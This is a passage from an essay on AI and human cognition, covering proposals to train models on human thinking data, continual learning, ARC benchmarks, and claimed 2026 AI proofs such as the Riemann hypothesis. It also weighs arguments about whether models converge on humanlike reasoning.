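Mineault and colleagues also looked at how success declines as tasks get longer. The task length at which the best model succeeds half the time rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. If a model were equally likely to fail at every moment, the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time would be about 0.3 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A ratio below 0.3 means that a model or person who gets through the early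 part of a task becomes less likely to fail later, as would happen if they noticed and corrected their mistakes.

The human figure could also reflect differences in skill among the people tested. Those without the right skills would drop out early while the rest carried on, which would lower the ratio even if nobody corrected a mistake.

The proposed remedy is to train ordinary networks on three kinds of data about thinking:

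- estimates of people's hidden mental steps, obtained by fitting psychological models to large amounts of behaviour;
- traces of the process, such as eye movements or recordings of people thinking aloud;
- brain recordings made while people do the tasks.

Mineault and colleagues suggest collecting about 500 hours of data and checking whether it helps before scaling up. They cite studies in which training on brain activity improved audio and video models, but they have not yet tested whether their remedy improves the abilities they think are missing.

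A result on ARC-AGI-2 counts against part of their case. They class the benchmark as a test of cognitive flexibility, one of the abilities they say ordinary data fails to teach. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on it in July 2026, apparently without training on brain recordings. The score still fits their broader view that models get good at whatever their training data covers, since developers can generate ARC-style puzzles in bulk. But it suggests that the data need not come from human minds.

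The remedy seems more promising for getting models to use the concepts people use. Ahn and colleagues' click-by-click records of 260 people solving ARC puzzles are a small example of such data. Researchers could train one copy of a model on people's thoughts while solving puzzles and another on the same people's final answers. If the first copy needed fewer puzzles and stated the intended rule more often, records of people's thoughts would be worth collecting.

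### Learning that lasts

People also keep what they learn. Mineault and colleagues point out that a teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours, whereas a current model must be retrained on huge amounts of data to learn something new. Training it only on the new material can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which changes to its weights damage what it learned before.

Test-time training avoids this problem by discarding the changes after each puzzle. A solver that has just worked out a rule about frames therefore starts the next puzzle without it. Even Chollet's formula assumes, for simplicity, that a system carries nothing over between tasks, though he notes that it could be extended to lifelong learning.

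The leading contest agents of December 2026 store what they learn outside the network. Frieder's agent keeps files for each game, and these remain when the model's context window (the text it can read at once) fills up and is reset. One of the selected entries switches to new weights after six hours, but these come from earlier training, not from the test games.

Storing a new fact in a file can't damage old skills. But the model has to find the right note and see that it applies, a retrieval step that people often fail at with analogies. Mvakde doubts that a harness will solve continual learning. Agents like Frieder's suggest that files can work well within a single game, but people use practiced skills, such as braking a car, without looking them up.

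Learning in the weights has also made some progress, on a much smaller scale. Networks trained on recordings from children's point of view usually process the scenes many times and in random order, which no child does. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a network that went through the video only once, in the order the child experienced it, and still learned which words go with which things.

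## Does AI need to reason as people do?

A machine that needed far more data than a child and thought unlike any person might still be extremely useful. Anyone who wants AI to have humanlike concepts therefore has to explain what those concepts would be good for.

### The case for shared concepts

Beger and colleagues, who include Melanie Mitchell, want models to use the abstractions people use. Such models should generalise as people expect, give explanations people can understand, and be safer to work with.

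Gemini's rule for "outside" in one ConceptARC puzzle shows why generalisation matters. The rule counted a cell as outside if a path of empty cells connected it to the edge of the grid. By that rule, a dog in a garden would be outside the garden as soon as somebody left the gate open, but its owner would say it was still inside until it walked out. The two concepts give the same result while the gate is shut, so the owner would have no warning that they differ.

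Some evidence supports this first claim, since o3 got far more ConceptARC grids right when it output the intended rule than when it output an unintended one. But ConceptARC counts a grid as correct only if it matches the one the intended rule gives, so a model could apply other concepts perfectly and still be scored as wrong. The result shows that shared concepts lead to the answers people expect, but not that they generalise better in any other sense.

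The evidence on explanations is more mixed. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of x*, Mitchell joked that a face-recognition system could explain its answer only by pointing to "these billions of numbers that I just computed". Reasoning models can do better, and even their strange rules are often easy to follow, such as "sort the shapes by size and break ties by colour number". Sharing people's concepts may matter more when explanations are long. A good test would show people a model's explanation and ask them to predict the model's next answer, which Beger and colleagues did not do.

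Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) claims that whether a model reasons like a person determines what people can trust it to do and how closely they need to supervise it. This claim about safety is so far only an argument. In the same article, Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

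Mitchell uses Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, as a cautionary tale. Hans tapped out answers with a hoof, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reliable only when the questioner knew the answer. Hans was reacting to people's tiny, unintentional movements. A farmer who used Hans to count sacks would have got the right answers until the first time the questioner didn't know the total.

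This is a good reason to check how a system gets its answers, but the method doesn't have to be human. A pocket calculator adds differently from a child, and people trust it more. To test the safety claim, researchers could take two models that score equally but use different concepts, have people supervise both, and count the mistakes the supervisors miss with each.

### Proteins and proofs

Some useful patterns may be beyond human concepts. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists tried for about fifty years to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved this problem for single proteins. It compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because parts that touch in the folded shape tend to change together during evolution. Biologists already knew about this tendency, but no person can work out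 the fold by looking at thousands of sequences.

AlphaFold relies partly on human ideas, since its designers built in some knowledge of three-dimensional geometry. But it would probably have lost much of its accuracy if they had restricted it to patterns that a person could grasp. Biologists can use its predictions without understanding the patterns behind them, because they can check the predictions by experiment.

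In November 2026, Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Nobody had given Claude a body, hard-coded core knowledge or a separate program for making analogies, so solving even a very hard formal problem doesn't require them. This poses a problem for a strong version of Lakoff and Johnson's theory, under which a system without a body should struggle with bodily metaphors. The hypothesis seems to involve such a metaphor, since it is the claim that certain numbers all lie on a line.

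The case for explicit symbols is stronger, since every line of a Lean proof consists of them, although Claude learned to write them in training.

It is also unclear how much the reasoning differed from a person's. Claude had learned mathematics from human texts, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians will have to study the proof to find out how much of the rest they would recognise. Reading its 17 million lines at two seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than three years. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks ("Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026) confirmed it. Reading that version would take about a week, though understanding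 it would take much longer.

### When the problem supplies the concepts

Defenders of humanlike concepts can reply that mathematics is a special case. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which is about networks of points joined by links. According to the conjecture, if removing any single link would still leave its two endpoints connected, then the network has a set of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In a triangle, going around the same loop twice is enough.

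A "bridge" here is a link whose removal would cut part of the network off from the rest. This definition determines whether any given link is a bridge, so the model's task did not require judging whether a plank, a loan or a politician counts as one. If a step in a proof is wrong, another mathematician or a program can find the mistake.

People often ask everyday questions without defining what the answer depends on, and with nobody to check it. In Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), host Sean Carroll describes asking models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 500 feet away to get a car washed. They recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. The person asking will notice this mistake but might miss one in a less familiar situation.

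GPT-5.6 Sol could solve an old mathematical problem but did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple-looking games, which seemed to illustrate the gap. Much of that failure came from the harness, however, and GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the hidden games two months later. In March, Mitchell had told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes world models and analogy, and that language models did not seem to have that capacity yet. Astra's result counts against that judgment, at least for games, because nobody tells ARC-AGI-3 players which concepts to use.

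The games still provide a check, because a level ends when the player wins. So the reply now works best for situations with no clear test of success, such as advising a family about a move. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar middle position, crediting models with real understanding in bounded domains but saying that they lack a body, lasting learning and a stable internal state.

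### Are models becoming like people anyway?

In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Chandra Sripada (2026), a professor of philosophy and psychiatry, considers it likely that language models and people converge on some of the same principles of intelligent thought. If good reasoners do tend to end up alike, there may be no need to choose between humanlike and capable AI.

Part of the evidence is that language models share behaviours psychologists documented in people long before the models existed. People remember the first and last words of a list best, and models also favour those words. People and models both have trouble with sentences like "A man that a woman that a child knows loves ran".

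Sripada's laboratory also looked inside a small model, Gemma 2B. It normally completes "The crayon is red, so you say the crayon is" with "red". The researchers added a rule at the beginning that swapped red and blue, and found some pathways in the network that favoured the habitual answer and others that favoured the rule's answer. When they made the rule very long, the model followed it less well, but only where the rule and the habit gave different answers. People show a similar conflict in the Stroop task, where they must name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue.

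Sripada's collaborator Richard Lewis studies reading. Wendy Sutton writes in *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* that the way a transformer retrieves earlier words predicts how long people's eyes rest on each word, though nobody trained the model to do that.

Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins suggest that such different systems might become alike because a hard task has fewer solutions than an easy one, an idea they call contravariance. For example, the rule "take the lower number" would soon fail in the puzzle with the frame and the dots if the solver had to handle a thousand versions of it.

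*Contravariance Theory* (2026) turns this idea into theorems. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the lists of numbers that two networks produce for the same input x. For certain common kinds of network, if both are minimal solutions to the same hard task, then

h₂(x) = A h₁(x)

for some fixed table of numbers A. A researcher who could detect "inside" in one network by a weighted sum of its numbers could then do the same in the other. But nobody has shown that the leading models are minimal solutions, and predicting text from the internet is not the task a child faces.

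The main objection to the convergence view is that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, kept conversations going largely by repeating what people typed, with small changes. Neuroskeptic (2026) replies in *AI and Human Self-Understanding* that modern models, unlike ELIZA, are as complex inside as they seem from outside. That rules out a trick as simple as ELIZA's, but a complex mechanism can still be quite unlike a person's.

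De Wynter (2026) generalizes the objection in *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* by building a small neural network inside a strategy game. Any sufficiently powerful medium, even LEGO, could in principle produce the same responses as a language model. De Wynter concludes that claims about humanlike attributes need explicit criteria for measuring those attributes.

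Sripada agrees that tallying similar and different behaviour won't settle the matter, and wants to compare core mechanisms instead. For example, models used to miscount the r's in "strawberry", but Sripada attributes this to models receiving tokens instead of letters and doesn't count it as a core difference. That seems reasonable, but if researchers can decide afterwards which mechanisms are core, they can find convergence almost anywhere.

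Sripada's comparison between transformers and production systems runs into this problem. A production system has a store of information and many if-then rules, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it", and cognitive scientists have long used such systems to model the mind. A transformer repeatedly updates a store of numbers x in roughly this way:

x ← x + (q · k)v.

Here q · k measures how well two lists of numbers match, and v is the information to add. Sripada interprets this as a soft if-then rule, "to the extent that k matches q, add v". But production systems, which are built from if-then rules, can carry out any computation, so we learn little from the transformer's resemblance to one. Engineers also designed this part of the transformer, so the model did not learn it in training.

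Language models also learn from human writing, so some of the similarity may be imitation. Imitation can't explain all of it, since small transformers trained on artificial tasks develop symbol-like heads too. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that when a feature of human thought appears in systems shaped by different pressures, it probably reflects a general principle. Its example is modularity, the division of a mind into specialised parts.

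Some of the convergence may also arise because people reason less abstractly than they think. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. When Carroll brought up the car wash, Sripada admitted to nearly saying "You should walk" too.

Even if Sripada is right, most of these similarities concern memory, grammar and habit. A model could remember a list of words exactly as people do and still put the dog outside when the gate is open. For Beger and colleagues' purposes, it matters more which rule a model chooses when several fit.

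### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

The ARC Prize Foundation is moving from testing whether machines can find a rule to testing whether they can invent something. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The test targets what the Foundation calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. Case and Danger describe the test's subject as "open-ended innovation".

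The Foundation thinks that in 2026 the leading systems showed they can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them. It cites the Riemann proof and OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids. It believes that these proofs drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely working out a goal, planning, remembering and exploring. But a person had posed the Riemann hypothesis 167 years earlier. First Proof, a project discussed in Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why*, likewise measures how well AI systems prove research-level statements, not whether they can come up with statements worth proving.

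Inventions like Riemann's are hard for people too, which is a problem for the Foundation because ARC Prize (2025) describes its tests as easy for people and hard for AI. It says that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when no such tasks remain. To stay easy for people, ARC-AGI-4 would have to require small inventions that most people can make, such as a useful new category for the objects in an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for tracking games was arguably an invention of this size, so the gap may already be narrower than the name suggests.

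There is a good argument that creating concepts is more of the same. A new concept can be a short name for a combination of old ones. Take the programming language with 16 words of 4 bits each that served to explain the shortest program, and suppose that "inside" takes ten of those words, or 40 bits, to define. A solver that spells out the definition in each of n puzzles needs 40n bits. If it adds "inside" as a seventeenth word, it pays 40 bits once and then about 4.1 bits per use, since log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1:

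40n compared with 40 + 4.1n.

Ignoring a tiny increase in the code length of the other words, the new word makes the total description shorter by the second puzzle, even counting its definition. It also makes later searches much easier, because the solver can try 17 single words almost instantly instead of searching through sequences of ten words. On this account, inventing a concept is the same kind of search as finding a rule, except that the solver evaluates the result over many puzzles.

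But this makes the feedback much slower. A solver can check a rule against its examples immediately, while a new concept may turn out to be useful only on problems that nobody has seen yet. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer soon after the attempt. So even if invention needs no new mechanism, it may need a different kind of training.

The Riemann proof could provide some evidence on this question. A Lean proof has to define any new notion before using it, so mathematicians can list the definitions Claude introduced. They can check how much longer the proof becomes without each definition, and whether anyone finds that definition useful for other theorems.
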